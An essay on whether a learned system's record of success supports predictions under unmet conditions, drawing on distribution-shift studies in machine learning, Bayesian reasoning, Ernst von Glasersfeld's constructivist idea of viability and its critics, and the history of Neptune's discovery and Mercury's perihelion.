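# Whether a learned system's past success is evidence about conditions it has not met

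## The question and the terms it needs

*Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* (Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a neural network trained on the records of American intensive-care patients to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The network scored 0.750 on other patients from the same American source, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means every sepsis case is ranked above all the other cases. It scored 0.676 on Swiss patients, although a network of the same design trained on Swiss records scored 0.748 on them.

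The question of what past success shows about untried conditions is much older than machine learning. David Hume asked what rational grounds anyone has to expect the sun to rise tomorrow. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) starts from Hume's question and points out that the learning theory of the 1980s explains success on new data only when they come from the same source as the old. Ernst von Glasersfeld, a constructivist philosopher, held that a thing's survival shows only that it is viable, meaning that it got past the constraints it met.

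### Terms

A learned system gets its behaviour from examples or feedback rather than from hand-written rules. Its training distribution is the kinds of input it was trained on and how often each occurred. Developers normally run a held-out test, which scores the finished system on examples kept out of training. This test detects a system that has only memorised its training examples. It cannot detect a system that relies on some peculiarity of the training distribution, because the held-out examples come from that same distribution. An input is out-of-distribution if the training distribution never or almost never produces it.

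A record of success is the set of conditions in which people tried a system and it did what they wanted. An unmet condition is one that appears in neither the system's training nor its record. The Swiss wards were an unmet condition for the American network until somebody tried the network there.

"What they wanted" must be defined before anyone can say whether success carried over. *NeuroPlast*, a paper on classifying medical images, describes a chest X-ray model trained on X-rays of children in Guangzhou. On X-rays from Qatar and Bangladesh, the model's accuracy fell from 97.9% to 79.5%, but it still caught 99.4% of the pneumonia cases. It flagged about four in ten of the normal X-rays, and these false alarms made up nearly all of its errors. A hospital with doctors to check every alarm might still say the model works.

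### Kinds of shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system met in training or testing and the cases it meets in use. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sorts shifts by which part of the joint distribution P(X, Y) changes, where X is the input and Y is the right answer. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs, P(X), changes, but the right answer to any given input, P(Y|X), stays the same. Under concept drift, the inputs stay the same but the right answers to them change. Label shift is a change in how often each answer occurs, while the inputs that go with each answer stay the same, as when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms don't change.

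Covariate shift covers two different situations. In the first, the inputs are new. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a car built for Europe encountering a Chinese traffic sign. In the second, the inputs are familiar but their frequencies change, as when a sign that was rare in the training images becomes common. Strictly, a change in frequencies alone doesn't present the system with a condition it hasn't met. If its average performance falls, the system was already weak on the inputs that have become common, but they were once too rare to affect the average much. A change in the relation between input and right answer can be harder to detect, because the inputs may look exactly as they did before.

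Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, developed a method for splitting a drop in accuracy among these causes. It compares errors on inputs common to the old and new distributions to measure the effect of a changed relation, then attributes the rest of the drop to changes in the inputs. In one test, a model trained on US census data from West Virginia predicted whether a person had a job. It was right 70% of the time in West Virginia and 61% of the time in Maryland. The method attributed about 6.3 percentage points of the drop to a changed relation, 1.4 to inputs that were rare or missing in West Virginia, and 0.8 to a larger share of hard but familiar cases. The model had no data on education, which affects employment and differed between the two samples. A new model with that one extra input was right 70% of the time in Maryland.

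The remedy depends on the kind of shift. Cai and colleagues also trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and then scored it on the general population. Rare or unseen inputs accounted for 17.2 points of the loss, and the other causes for almost none. New data from all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. In another case, where young people were only over-represented in the training data, giving more weight to the older people raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. Reweighting could not have helped the first model, because its training data included no older people.

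### The same conditions, a named new one, or any new one

People often confuse three questions that need different evidence: whether the system will keep working in the same conditions, whether it will work in one specified new condition, and whether it will work in any new condition.

A held-out test is good evidence of how a system will perform under the same conditions, and statistics supplies the margin of error. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists three requirements for this inference: test data that played no part in building the system, independent draws from one fixed distribution, and enough of them. If a system gets 950 of 1,000 such cases right, its long-run accuracy on that distribution is very probably between 93.6% and 96.4%. "The same conditions" can mean the fixed questions of a test or the wider population of similar questions, and *Expanding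 the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, separates accuracy on the two. Accuracy on the wider population is more uncertain, and two language models can differ significantly on the fixed questions without differing significantly on the population.

Inferring how a system will perform in a specific new condition requires evidence from outside the original test. Freiesleben and Zezulka call this inference extrapolation, and their requirements for it include stable performance across related problems and distributions. The most direct evidence is a trial in the new condition, such as the one that revealed the sepsis network's weakness on Swiss patients. Often such a trial is impossible because the condition lies in the future or is too dangerous to try.

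The claim that a system will succeed in every new condition is far larger, and success in one new condition supports it only weakly. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) trained language models to judge how the second sentence in a pair follows from the first. They used 128 examples from one collection of sentence pairs, then tested the models on seven other collections. The largest version of a model called OPT scored 96.1% on the collection it had trained on and 86.0% on one of the new ones, but 49.7% on another, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers also checked whether models that did better than expected on one new collection tended to do so on the others. They found no stable pattern, as results on two collections could rise together for one model and move in opposite directions for another. The models are small by 2026 standards and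 were tested on a single task, so the lack of a pattern may not hold elsewhere, but it is enough to show that a good result on one unfamiliar test set does not justify a general claim.

Engineers of safety-critical systems tend to deal with this by limiting what they claim. They specify an operational design domain, the range of conditions for which they assert that the system is safe. Hodge and colleagues say that nobody may assume the guarantees hold outside that domain.

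### Broad, Narrow and Weak

Evidence supports a hypothesis by counting against its rivals. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Evidence and Evolution*, a review of Elliott Sober's book of that name, gives the simplest rule, the Law of Likelihood: evidence E favours hypothesis H₁ over H₂ if and only if E is more probable given H₁ than given H₂. Bayes' theorem adds how plausible each hypothesis was to begin with (its prior probability). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* sets it out as a ratio:

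$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)} \times \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

The evidence E affects the odds between H₁ and H₂ only through the likelihood ratio, P(E|H₁)/P(E|H₂). If that ratio is 1, the odds don't change, however much evidence there is.

Suppose a system goes through a series of tests in familiar conditions and will later face one new condition. There are three hypotheses about it:

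- Broad: it works everywhere. Prior 0.3.
- Narrow: it works only in the tested conditions. Prior 0.3.
- Weak: it passes each test half the time and fails in the new condition. Prior 0.4.

The system survives the new condition only if Broad is true, so before any testing the chance of survival is 0.3. Now it passes n tests in a row. That record has probability 1 under Broad, 1 under Narrow and (1/2)ⁿ under Weak, and the chance of survival becomes

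$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.3 + 0.4 \times (1/2)^n}$$

| Tests passed | Chance of passing the next familiar test | Chance of surviving the new condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.8000 | 0.3000 |
| 1 | 0.8750 | 0.3750 |
| 3 | 0.9615 | 0.4615 |
| 10 | 0.9997 | 0.4997 |
| 20 | 1.0000 | 0.5000 |

(The last row is rounded.) The early passes raise the chance of survival because they make Weak less probable, and half of the probability Weak loses goes to Broad. After ten passes, Weak's probability is below one in a thousand, so further passes can add almost nothing. Even a million more would not lift the chance of survival above 0.5, because Broad and Narrow make the same record equally probable. Meanwhile, the system has become almost certain to pass the next familiar test, and it is easy to mistake that confidence for confidence about the new condition.

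Pairs like Broad and Narrow are easy to construct for real learners. Aaronson and colleagues imagine a network that learns to tell cats from dogs on photographs whose top-left pixel is always red. The network may have learned to tell cats from dogs, or it may equally have learned a rule that gives the right answer when the pixel is red and the wrong one when it is yellow. Both rules fit all the training photographs, and a held-out test with the same red pixel would not distinguish them. Underspecification is the state in which many different systems fit the training data and the held-out test equally well.

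Often the rivals agree only approximately within the window where measurements are taken, and the limit on choosing correctly between them is then less strict. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) compares the sine curve with a degree-nine polynomial that approximates it. Between −π and π the two stay within about 1% of each other, but at 3π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is close to 800. The small gap inside the window would be enough to tell them apart with perfect measurements, but may not be with noisy ones. If the typical gap is a hundredth of the noise, a bound proved in the paper implies that no method restricted to 100 measurements inside the window can guarantee the right choice more than 52% of the time. With 10,000 measurements the limit rises only to 69%.

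Passing a test on which Broad and Narrow differ would raise the chance of survival above 0.5. A stress test uses conditions chosen because they differ from the training distribution. Suppose testers find a milder version of the new condition, in which a Narrow system would pass by luck one time in five. After the ten familiar passes, one pass there raises the chance of survival to about 0.83, and a second raises it to 0.96. Aguilar and colleagues reach a similar result for curves: data from a strip just past the edge of the window can separate candidates that look alike within it. This depends on the candidates differing near the edge, because a system that fails only far out will also pass the mild test.

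The alternative is a reason to give Broad and Narrow unequal priors. With priors of 0.48 for Broad, 0.12 for Narrow and 0.4 for Weak, ten passes bring the chance of survival to 0.80, which is the new maximum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that simplicity, freedom from ad hoc clauses and a credible causal mechanism can bear on priors. Aaronson and colleagues favour sparsity, which means preferring the rule that depends on the fewest features. Here, that is the rule that ignores the corner pixel.

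Nelson Goodman's objection to such preferences dates from 1946. Let "grue" mean green until 1 January 2030 and blue thereafter. Every emerald that has looked green so far fits "emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "emeralds are green". People who had grown up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" would need a date to define "green", which would seem as contrived to them as "grue" does to us. Aaronson and colleagues reply that experience comes already divided into features, such as the time and the kind of stone, and that the grue rule needs both of these where the green rule needs only one. Their reply therefore depends on how experience is divided into features.

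A learned system's inductive bias, its tendency to extend limited data in one way and not another, acts something like a prior. Aguilar and colleagues trained one network on the plain number x and an identical one on sin x and cos x. Both had an error of 0.3% inside the window. Beyond it, the first network's error was 155.9% and the second's was still 0.3%. If the true curve had been the polynomial, the second network would have been off by 99.8%. Its bias helped because the true curve was periodic, which the researchers knew but which could not be inferred from the scores inside the window. Formal bounds on error after a shift also need some assumption of this kind. Such an assumption is hard to find for large language models. According to *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026), forecasts of how they generalise still rest on heuristics from past experiments.

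All these figures also depend on the list of hypotheses being complete. If the system went into the new condition and passed, the arithmetic would eliminate Narrow and Weak and give Broad a probability of 1. That would be too high, because the list omits systems that work in the familiar conditions and in this new one but fail in some other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that evidence can push the probability of every known rival close to zero and still leave room for one that nobody has thought of. Adding "it fails somewhere else" to the list does not help much, because that covers many hypotheses at once and, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes, there is no objective basis for saying how probable such a bundle makes the evidence.

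## Von Glasersfeld's account of viability and constraints

Ernst von Glasersfeld also thought that a record of success does not rule out rivals nobody has thought of, but he came to this view through biology and the theory of knowledge and made almost no use of probability. According to his doctrine, radical constructivism, people build their knowledge out of their own experience and cannot check it against a world beyond experience. *The Contradictions in the Constructivist Discourse*, a critical paper, describes this as perhaps the dominant theory of knowledge in education. He wrote mostly about whether successful knowledge resembles reality, and much less about whether it will keep succeeding when conditions change. Readers can easily assume that his arguments about the first question also settle the second.

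### Checking a picture against the world

In *The Concepts of Adaptation and Viability in a Radical Constructivist Theory of Knowledge* (1981), von Glasersfeld recalls that he revered Wittgenstein's *Tractatus* as a mathematics student in the 1930s. Then he noticed its remark that we must compare a picture with reality to discover whether it is true, and he could not see how anyone would do this. The ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus had raised the same difficulty using an apple. Someone who doubts that the apple is yellow and sweet can look again or take another bite, but this only gives them more perceptions, never the apple as it was before anyone perceived it. Von Glasersfeld and Cobb (1983), in *Knowledge as Environmental Fit*, compare the problem to asking how much a telescope magnifies when nobody can see or measure its objects in any other way.

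Von Glasersfeld (2001), in *The Radical Constructivist View of Science*, adds an example from Einstein. A man sees the hands of a watch move and hears it tick, but he cannot open the case. He may work out a mechanism that explains everything he observes, but he can't be sure it is the only one that would. Two such mechanisms could move the hands identically for years at room temperature but differently in a freezer, so the watch also illustrates underspecification. Von Glasersfeld himself is interested in the closed case because it prevents the man from ever comparing his mechanism with the real one.

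### What constraints do

If knowledge doesn't work by resembling the world, something else has to explain why some of it works. Von Glasersfeld took his explanation from Darwin's theory of evolution, as read by the anthropologist Gregory Bateson. In 1967 Bateson pointed out that the theory rests on constraints rather than causes, meaning that it explains an outcome by what ruled out the alternatives. Organisms get their features from mutation and other variation, not from the environment, which removes the organisms that run into one of its constraints. Any organism that avoids the constraints survives, however it does so. Von Glasersfeld's examples were the cardinals, cockroaches, bats, catfish and mushrooms around Athens, Georgia, where he was living, which had all found entirely different ways of surviving in the same place.

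Von Glasersfeld (1984) wrote in *An Introduction to Radical Constructivism* that the environment can be "held responsible for extinction, but never for survival". He also rejected the phrase "survival of the fittest", because on this theory a species either survives or dies out, and there are no degrees in between. A species that barely survived a drought has the same record as one that the drought hardly affected, so ranking them requires some other standard.

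Von Glasersfeld (1998) argues in *Anticipation in the Constructivist Theory of Cognition* that a trait that counts as an adaptation to certain conditions must have been in the genome before those conditions arose. Selection cannot favour a trait for its usefulness in conditions that have not yet occurred. If a species survives a wholly new kind of change, it does so because it happened to have the traits it needed.

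Von Glasersfeld's "never for survival" goes too far. If frost has killed every plant that can't stand frost, that explains fairly well why all the plants still in the garden can. Survivors also give some indication of the environment's real structure, although von Glasersfeld wrote in 1981 that extinct species give the only indication we may get. If a key opens a lock, we can rule out every lock that the key would not have opened. But a survivor cannot show how many other ways of surviving there were.

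Von Glasersfeld did not put any of this in symbols, but sets make it more exact. Let C be all the organisms that variation could produce, and let Eᵢ be those that constraint i eliminates. After n constraints, the viable organisms are

$$V_n = C \setminus (E_1 \cup E_2 \cup \dots \cup E_n)$$

Survival shows that an organism belongs to Vₙ. A new constraint eliminates another set, Eₙ₊₁, and in general an organism in Vₙ may or may not belong to it. The one exception is when Eₙ₊₁ lies wholly inside the union of the earlier eliminated sets, because then the new constraint eliminates no survivors. A plant that has survived a night at −20 °C will very probably survive one at −10 °C, even if it has never met that temperature, because the milder frost kills hardly any plants that can survive the harder one. A record of survival can therefore support a prediction about an unmet condition, but a gardener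 who makes that prediction also relies on knowledge of frost, which a list of surviving plants does not include.

### Fit and match

Von Glasersfeld's best-known illustration contrasts "match" with "fit". Paint matches a wall if it has the same colour, and a key fits a lock if it opens it. He remarks that burglars open our doors with keys shaped quite unlike our own. The version he wrote with Cobb adds a paper clip, a hairpin and a credit card. Fit is a capacity of the key, and nobody can work out the inside of the lock from the fact that something opened it.

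He then applies the idea to knowledge. Concepts and theories are viable, he wrote in 1981, as long as they "more or less reliably get us what we want". That makes viability relative to a purpose and to the kinds of experience a person has, which is why he could call Newton's physics perfectly viable for everyday life. If a construct has survived for some time, that shows only that it was viable "up to that point", under the constraints it had already met. It doesn't show that the construct is the only possible one, because innumerable others might have done as well.

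Von Glasersfeld and Cobb explain where the comparison with evolution fails. An organism cannot change a gene that turns out to be harmful, so only the population gets corrected, through deaths. A thinker can notice that a plan is going wrong, drop it and try another. A network left unchanged after training is like the organism, while its developers, who can retrain or replace it, are like the thinker, provided that they hear about its failures.

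### Repeating what worked

In the 1981 text, von Glasersfeld describes the simplest form of induction as an organism's tendency to repeat what led to a satisfactory experience. He thinks this is the psychologist Edward Thorndike's Law of Effect, and it requires no awareness on the organism's part. It rests on Hume's assumption that future experience will not be altogether different from past experience. The cybernetician Heinz von Foerster, an ally of von Glasersfeld's, counted the same assumption among the rules of scientific method. Müller quotes his wording in *What is Radical about Radical Constructivism?*: "Rules observed in the past shall apply to the future." Von Foerster thought the method that included this rule did harm in the study of anything that evolves, such as a growing child or a society in transition.

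Von Glasersfeld also conjectured that organisms apply induction to induction. An organism that has benefited from finding regularities starts looking for them for their own sake and seeks out new experiences in which to find them. He offered this to explain why people solve puzzles. If he is right, this tendency also gives an organism a reason to try unfamiliar conditions before it has to, and so to experience a wider range of them.

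In his paper with Cobb, von Glasersfeld says there is no conceivable logical reason why the future should resemble the past, however often the sun has risen. People assume that it will for practical reasons, because otherwise they could predict nothing. But in 1998 he described catching a train from Brussels to Liège, which he expected to go there because it had done so "often enough to warrant my anticipation". He also accepted that door handles and light switches do not work every time, only often enough for us to keep our faith in them. The two passages are compatible if the first is about proof and the second about reasonable expectation. An aside in his 1984 essay supports this reading. He says there that theories either prove reliable in further experience or do not, unless we bring in probability, and then we have given up the demand that knowledge be certain. Much of the sceptical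 argument loses its force against someone who never made that demand.

### Features that nobody took into account

Hume's assumption that the future will resemble the past doesn't specify in what respect. Whether two situations count as the same depends on which features somebody chose to compare. Von Glasersfeld points out that a field mouse and an elephant are the same to someone sorting mammals from other animals, and that two eggs of the same shape and colour are very different if one is six weeks old.

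Suppose a creature has learned to deal with situations that have features a, b and c, and now meets one with a, b, c and x. If it takes no account of x, it treats the situation as familiar and acts as before. Von Glasersfeld, following the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, calls this assimilation. Often nothing goes wrong and the creature never notices x. If the result isn't what it expected, the disturbance may lead it to examine features it had ignored. It may then pick out x and treat a-b-c-x differently from a-b-c in future, which he calls accommodation.

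This is a good description of what happens when a learned system meets a condition it has not met before. Cai and colleagues' employment model had no data on education, so it gave the same answer for any two people who matched on the features it had, whatever their schooling. It kept doing this in Maryland, where it performed worse. The researchers made the accommodation by building a new model that included education. The old model could not have made it, because its inputs contained no information that its answers were wrong.

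Assimilation can go on for a long time if nobody checks the results. Riegler (2001), in *Towards a Radical Constructivist Understanding of Science*, quotes von Glasersfeld as saying that to find a fit "simply means not to notice any discrepancies". By that definition, people can build a long record of fit by looking carelessly. When somebody notices a failure, they still have to find x. According to the 1998 paper, scientists would recreate the situation, then add elements one at a time until the change appears. This can take a while, and it only works for elements that someone has thought of trying.

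Suchting (1992), in *Constructivism Deconstructed*, attacks the account through one of its examples. A small child at first treats a kitten like a doll, but the kitten's reactions upset the child's expectations, and the child comes to believe that it moves by itself, sees, hears and feels pain. Suchting asks how the child could assimilate kittens to dolls without already having the idea that kittens are different. This seems to misread assimilation, which requires only that the child overlook the difference. His stronger objection is that nothing in the kitten's outward behaviour obliges the child to suppose that it sees or feels pain. A failure shows that the old scheme needs changing, but many changes would account for it, and they may lead to different predictions about the next animal. So a repaired system has the same problem as the original, because its rivals also fit everything so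 far, including the failure.

Every new situation has some feature that earlier ones lacked, even if it is only the date. A record of success in varied cases can show that the differences among them did not matter much. It gives no evidence about the effect of changing a feature that was the same in all of them, such as the red pixel in the corner of Aaronson and colleagues' photographs.

### The bricklayer

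Some constraints come from the builder's own materials. A bricklayer who uses only bricks finds that every door and window needs an arch to hold up the wall above it. Von Glasersfeld says that if the bricklayer takes this for a law of the world, he makes much the same mistake as Kant, who believed that all geometry had to be Euclidean. The bricklayer's rule has always worked and will keep working as long as he builds only in brick, so he would have to use something else, such as a steel beam, to discover that the rule depends on the material.

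According to the 1981 text, people's bricks are the ideas of space, time, identity and change that we form as infants. Learned systems have something comparable. Aguilar and colleagues' two networks had the same record inside the window but differed outside it because one worked from the plain number x and the other from sin x and cos x.

The bricklayer example also suggests why failures are hard to interpret. Von Glasersfeld held that we encounter the real world only where our constructions break down, and that we can describe a breakdown only in the concepts we used to build what broke. Even a long list of failures would therefore not give us a picture of the world. That seems right about a single failure, since the fault could lie in the materials or in the ground. It seems less convincing when houses of brick, timber and steel all collapse on the same slope, which suggests that the fault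 is in the ground.

McCarthy and Sears (2000), in *Science Education*, overstate their case when they accuse von Glasersfeld of allowing no constraints from reality, only those that come from our own earlier constructions. In his 1984 essay he calls constraints the only aspect of the real world that enters experience, and he and Cobb say that some constraints on experience are altogether outside our control. But he gave his critics some grounds for the charge in 1981, when he credited Piaget with showing that "many, if not all" of the constraints on experience stem from our own construction.

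Riegler defends the more extreme version against the obvious question of whether a constructivist could walk through a closed door. He answers that each experience builds on earlier ones and limits what can come next. The idea of a door and the experience of bumping into it belong to an old and tightly connected network of constructs, so nobody can simply decide to change one of them. This might explain why we can't wish away a door we know about. It is less able to explain why people walk into a very clean glass door, since they had formed no idea that a door was there. Conditions that people have not met before often surprise them in this way, and an account that derived every constraint from earlier constructions would have trouble explaining why.

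### No picture and no warrant

Von Glasersfeld's texts suggest that success does not show that a construct resembles reality (the no-picture claim). They also suggest that success gives no reason to expect more success under changed conditions (the no-warrant claim).

Von Glasersfeld argues for the no-picture claim in many texts, on the grounds that we cannot compare knowledge with reality and that many different keys can open one lock. He mostly leaves the no-warrant claim implicit. In the clearest passage, from 1981, he writes that "if the environment should change" tomorrow, certain organisms that are viable now may cease to be so, while others may survive. He doesn't discuss whether a long and varied record would improve an organism's chances.

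The remark in the paper with Cobb that there is no logical reason why the future should resemble the past applies as much to an unchanged future as to a changed one, though it sounds like an outright statement of the no-warrant claim. In the example of Broad, Narrow and Weak, the same ten passes supported a confident forecast about the next familiar test and a much weaker one about the new condition. Hume's argument denies logical certainty to both forecasts but doesn't explain why one is stronger. Von Glasersfeld's account of constraints does, because the record shows that the system got past the constraints in the familiar conditions, and the new condition may contain others.

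The no-picture claim does not entail the no-warrant claim. A burglar who has no idea what the inside of a lock looks like, but has opened the same door with his key every night for a year, has good reason to expect it to open tonight. If he notices that one builder put up the whole street, he also has some reason to try the key next door. Müller reports a historical example from von Foerster, in which Ptolemy's earth-centred astronomy was predicting as accurately as ever when Copernicus's system displaced it. Even a perfect picture would not guarantee success under changed conditions, just as an exact copy of the owner's key is useless once the owner has changed the lock.

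The no-picture claim does block one argument for expecting success elsewhere. A realist may say that a theory has succeeded because it is true, and that a true general theory also holds in conditions where nobody has tried it. If success is no evidence of truth, this argument can't get started. Other arguments remain, such as the gardener's reasoning about frost or an ordinary induction from many varied conditions. (There are also theorems that derive a model of the world from success, provided the success covers a broad enough range of tasks.)

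Both claims draw on the premise that many constructs would have met the same constraints. To support the no-warrant claim, von Glasersfeld would also have to show that a good share of those constructs would fail in the new condition, and that there is no reason to favour the ones that would succeed. He shows neither. He says that there are infinitely many possible solutions, but they could all behave alike in a given new condition.

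### Success, facts and truth

According to von Glasersfeld, the most frequent objection to constructivism is that it denies reality. He replied in 2001 that it denies only that we can rationally know a reality beyond our experience. According to 3:16 AM's *(Radical) Constructivism*, the realist's main objection is instead that the constructivist cannot do without realist presuppositions. Applied to viability, this objection would be that calling a key successful requires knowing that the door opened, which is a fact about the door. If people can know such facts, they have the access to reality that von Glasersfeld says nobody has. Otherwise, they don't know which constructs are viable.

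Von Glasersfeld answers that success is itself a matter of experience. A person's goals belong to their experiential world, and all that matters is whether a construct does what the person expected of it. The burglar needs to find himself inside, but he doesn't need a theory of what "inside" is like when nobody is there. This is consistent, but it reduces success to apparent success, so a failure that nobody ever notices doesn't count as one. A hospital could hardly accept that. The sepsis network's record depends on somebody knowing which patients really had sepsis, and if the diagnoses were wrong, the record is wrong too, even if nobody finds out. The point about unmet conditions still holds if one sides with the realist here, because even if we know every past outcome for a fact, we haven't seen what the system does under a constraint it has never met.

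Müller adds that radical scepticism could equally be applied to the theory of viability itself. Von Glasersfeld had accepted this from the start. In 1981 he wrote that his principle applied to his own model as much as to any other. People can therefore judge the theory, like any other, by whether it works.

Suchting doubts that von Glasersfeld's account offers anything new. He reads a 1989 essay by von Glasersfeld as ordinary empiricism in unfamiliar words, translating "adapted" as "confirmed", "scheme" as "theory" and "perturbation" as "disconfirmation". Von Glasersfeld's reply, *Constructivism Reconstructed* (1998), is sarcastic about Suchting's method, which von Glasersfeld expects to work best on readers who don't have the original essay. He gives a better answer in his 1981 text, where he warns that even when we speak of "confirmation", we must not take continued viability for truth.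 So "confirmed" and "viable" may describe the same record but lead people to different conclusions. Suchting's translation makes no difference for conditions outside the record, because a confirmed theory can fail there as easily as a viable one.

McCarthy and Sears raise the objection that matters most for untried conditions. They first argue that viability is too easy to achieve, because any belief that somebody still holds has been viable so far. But von Glasersfeld did distinguish a belief that lasts from one that succeeds. In 1998 he noted that people keep trusting remedies that have repeatedly failed, especially if someone gives them a metaphysical reason why the remedies ought to work. McCarthy and Sears then argue that true beliefs tend to pass later tests and false ones tend not to. If so, a belief's survival is some evidence that it is true, and its truth would be a reason to expect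 it to survive further tests. The Law of Likelihood supports this argument when the false belief had a real chance of failing the test, but not when the false belief, like Narrow, would have passed every test so far. McCarthy and Sears themselves point to the solution, saying that people get better at telling true beliefs from false ones as they learn to design better tests.

Suchting also shows that people can sometimes state exactly how far a past success extends. His example is the Galilean transformations, the equations that classical physics used to convert measurements between moving observers. Special relativity replaced them with more general equations, but physicists kept the old ones as approximations with limits they could specify exactly. Suchting uses this to argue that knowledge can be objective without being immutable. The example also applies to untried conditions, because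 a physicist can now say in advance whether the old equations will be accurate enough at a speed at which nobody has tested them. But physicists needed special relativity to find those limits, and could not have worked them out from the old equations' successes at low speeds alone.

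## Newton's mechanics, Neptune and Mercury

Newton's physics, which von Glasersfeld called viable for everyday life, was also his example of a theory that fails elsewhere. In *The Concepts of Adaptation and Viability in a Radical Constructivist Theory*, he wrote that it is "true" for the working engineer but "false" for a small group of specialised scientists, who enter realms of experience where its predictions break down. (The engineers' territory has shrunk since 1981, because navigation satellites have clocks that need correcting for relativity.)

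The realm in which Newton's law of gravitation was accurate did not match the range of what nineteenth-century astronomers had already observed. Under this law, any two bodies attract each other with a force proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. Astronomers used it to find Neptune, an unknown planet more than one and a half times as far from the Sun as the farthest planet they knew. Yet the law's predictions were slightly wrong for Mercury, which people had been watching since antiquity.

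### Neptune

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781. Astronomers then found that earlier observers had recorded it as a star from 1690 onwards, and in 1821 Alexis Bouvard showed that no single orbit fitted both the old sightings and the new ones.

The German astronomer Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel tried changing the law of gravity. *That Star Is Not on the Map* (Krajnović, 2021) describes how he supposed that Saturn might pull on Uranus as if it had one mass and on the Sun as if it had another. He gave this up in October 1823, because the mass of Saturn he needed to explain Uranus's motion disagreed with the one that explained Saturn's effect on Jupiter. Later he swung pendulums made with gold, marble, water, meteorite and other materials, and found that gravity acted equally on all of them to within 6 parts in 10,000. By 1840 he was telling a public audience to expect a planet beyond Uranus.

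Urbain Le Verrier took up the problem in Paris in 1845. Laskar (2017), in *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune*, follows his work through the proceedings of the French Academy of Sciences. Le Verrier recalculated the pull of Jupiter and Saturn on Uranus and rechecked the observations, but the remaining discrepancy was too large to be observational error. He rejected drag from an ether, a large moon and a passing comet as explanations. He would change the law of gravity only as a last resort, because whenever others had blamed the law before, closer study had shown they were wrong. Alexis Clairaut, for example, had proposed an extra term in the law in 1747 to explain the Moon's motion, but withdrew it two years later when a better calculation made it unnecessary. The remaining explanation was an unknown planet, which Le Verrier first assumed was twice as far from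 the Sun as Uranus. He then worked out what mass and orbit would produce the discrepancy.

Urbain Le Verrier published a full orbit for the predicted planet on 31 August 1846 and wrote to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory on 18 September. Galle and Heinrich d'Arrest found Neptune on 23 September, the day the letter arrived, 52 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree) from the predicted place. A planet at a random point along the zodiac would be that close to the prediction about once in 200 times.

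Le Verrier predicted Neptune's position much more accurately than its orbit. He put its average distance from the Sun at 36.2 times the Earth's and said that it must lie between 35.0 and 37.9, but the true figure is about 30. His mass for the planet was about double the real one. In 1848 the physicist Jacques Babinet told the Academy that nobody any longer believed the calculated planet and the real one were the same. Le Verrier replied that he had made Neptune a little too distant and a little too heavy, and that the two errors had offset each other in its pull on Uranus. Nothing would have offset an error in its direction. By his account, Neptune had disturbed Uranus noticeably only between 1812 and 1842, so the observations could show where it was in those years but much less about the rest of its orbit. This is another case of underspecification, since many pairs of mass and distance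 fitted the data about equally well. All of them put Neptune in roughly the same part of the sky, which was enough for Galle to find it.

### Mercury

Le Verrier then went back to Mercury. The planet sometimes crosses the face of the Sun, and astronomers can time these transits very precisely. His calculations did not match the timings of 21 transits from 1697 to 1848. In 1859 he reported that he could fit them all to within a second by adding 38 arcseconds per century to the motion of Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit nearest the Sun. An arcsecond is a sixtieth of an arcminute. Simon Newcomb raised the figure to 42.95 in 1882, according to *Empirical Foundations of Relativistic Gravity*.

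Berche and Medina (2024), in *The advance of Mercury's perihelion*, give later values for each contribution:

| Contribution to the perihelion's motion, as seen from the Earth | Arcseconds per century |
| --- | --- |
| Slow turning of the Earth's own axis | 5025.6 |
| Pull of Venus | 277.9 |
| Pull of Jupiter | 153.6 |
| Pull of the Earth | 90.0 |
| Other planets and the Sun's shape | 10.0 |
| Total | 5557.2 |
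| Observed | 5599.7 |
| Unexplained | 42.6 |

The unexplained part is less than 1% of the total. Le Verrier considered raising his estimate of Venus's mass by a tenth, but then the calculated change in the tilt of the Earth's axis would have disagreed with observations. So he proposed an unseen planet inside Mercury's orbit, or a swarm of small bodies there. He had used the same kind of reasoning to explain Uranus's orbit in 1846, and its success gave him another reason to trust Newton's law.

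That December a country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, wrote that he had watched a planet cross the Sun in March. Le Verrier arrived at his house unannounced on New Year's Eve, inspected his instruments and presented the observation to the Academy two days later. He called the planet Vulcan. *Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion* (2022) gives its expected mass as about 1/17 of Mercury's and its distance from the Sun as about 0.14 of the Earth's. Le Verrier kept looking for Vulcan, as did others long after him, but it does not exist.

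Other astronomers tried altering the law of gravity. Asaph Hall found that it would match Mercury's motion if gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. But under his law the perihelion of every planet would advance by about a tenth of an arcsecond per orbit, or about 10 arcseconds a century for the Earth. Berche and Medina note that the new exponent spoiled the results for the other planets.

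In 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the whole remainder. On this theory, the perihelion advances in each orbit by an extra angle

$$\Delta\varphi = \frac{6\pi G M}{c^2 a(1-e^2)}$$

Here G is the gravitational constant, M is the Sun's mass, c is the speed of light, a is half the orbit's longest diameter, and e is the orbit's eccentricity (how far it departs from a circle). The extra advance is 43.0 arcseconds a century for Mercury, 3.8 for the Earth and 0.002 for Uranus.

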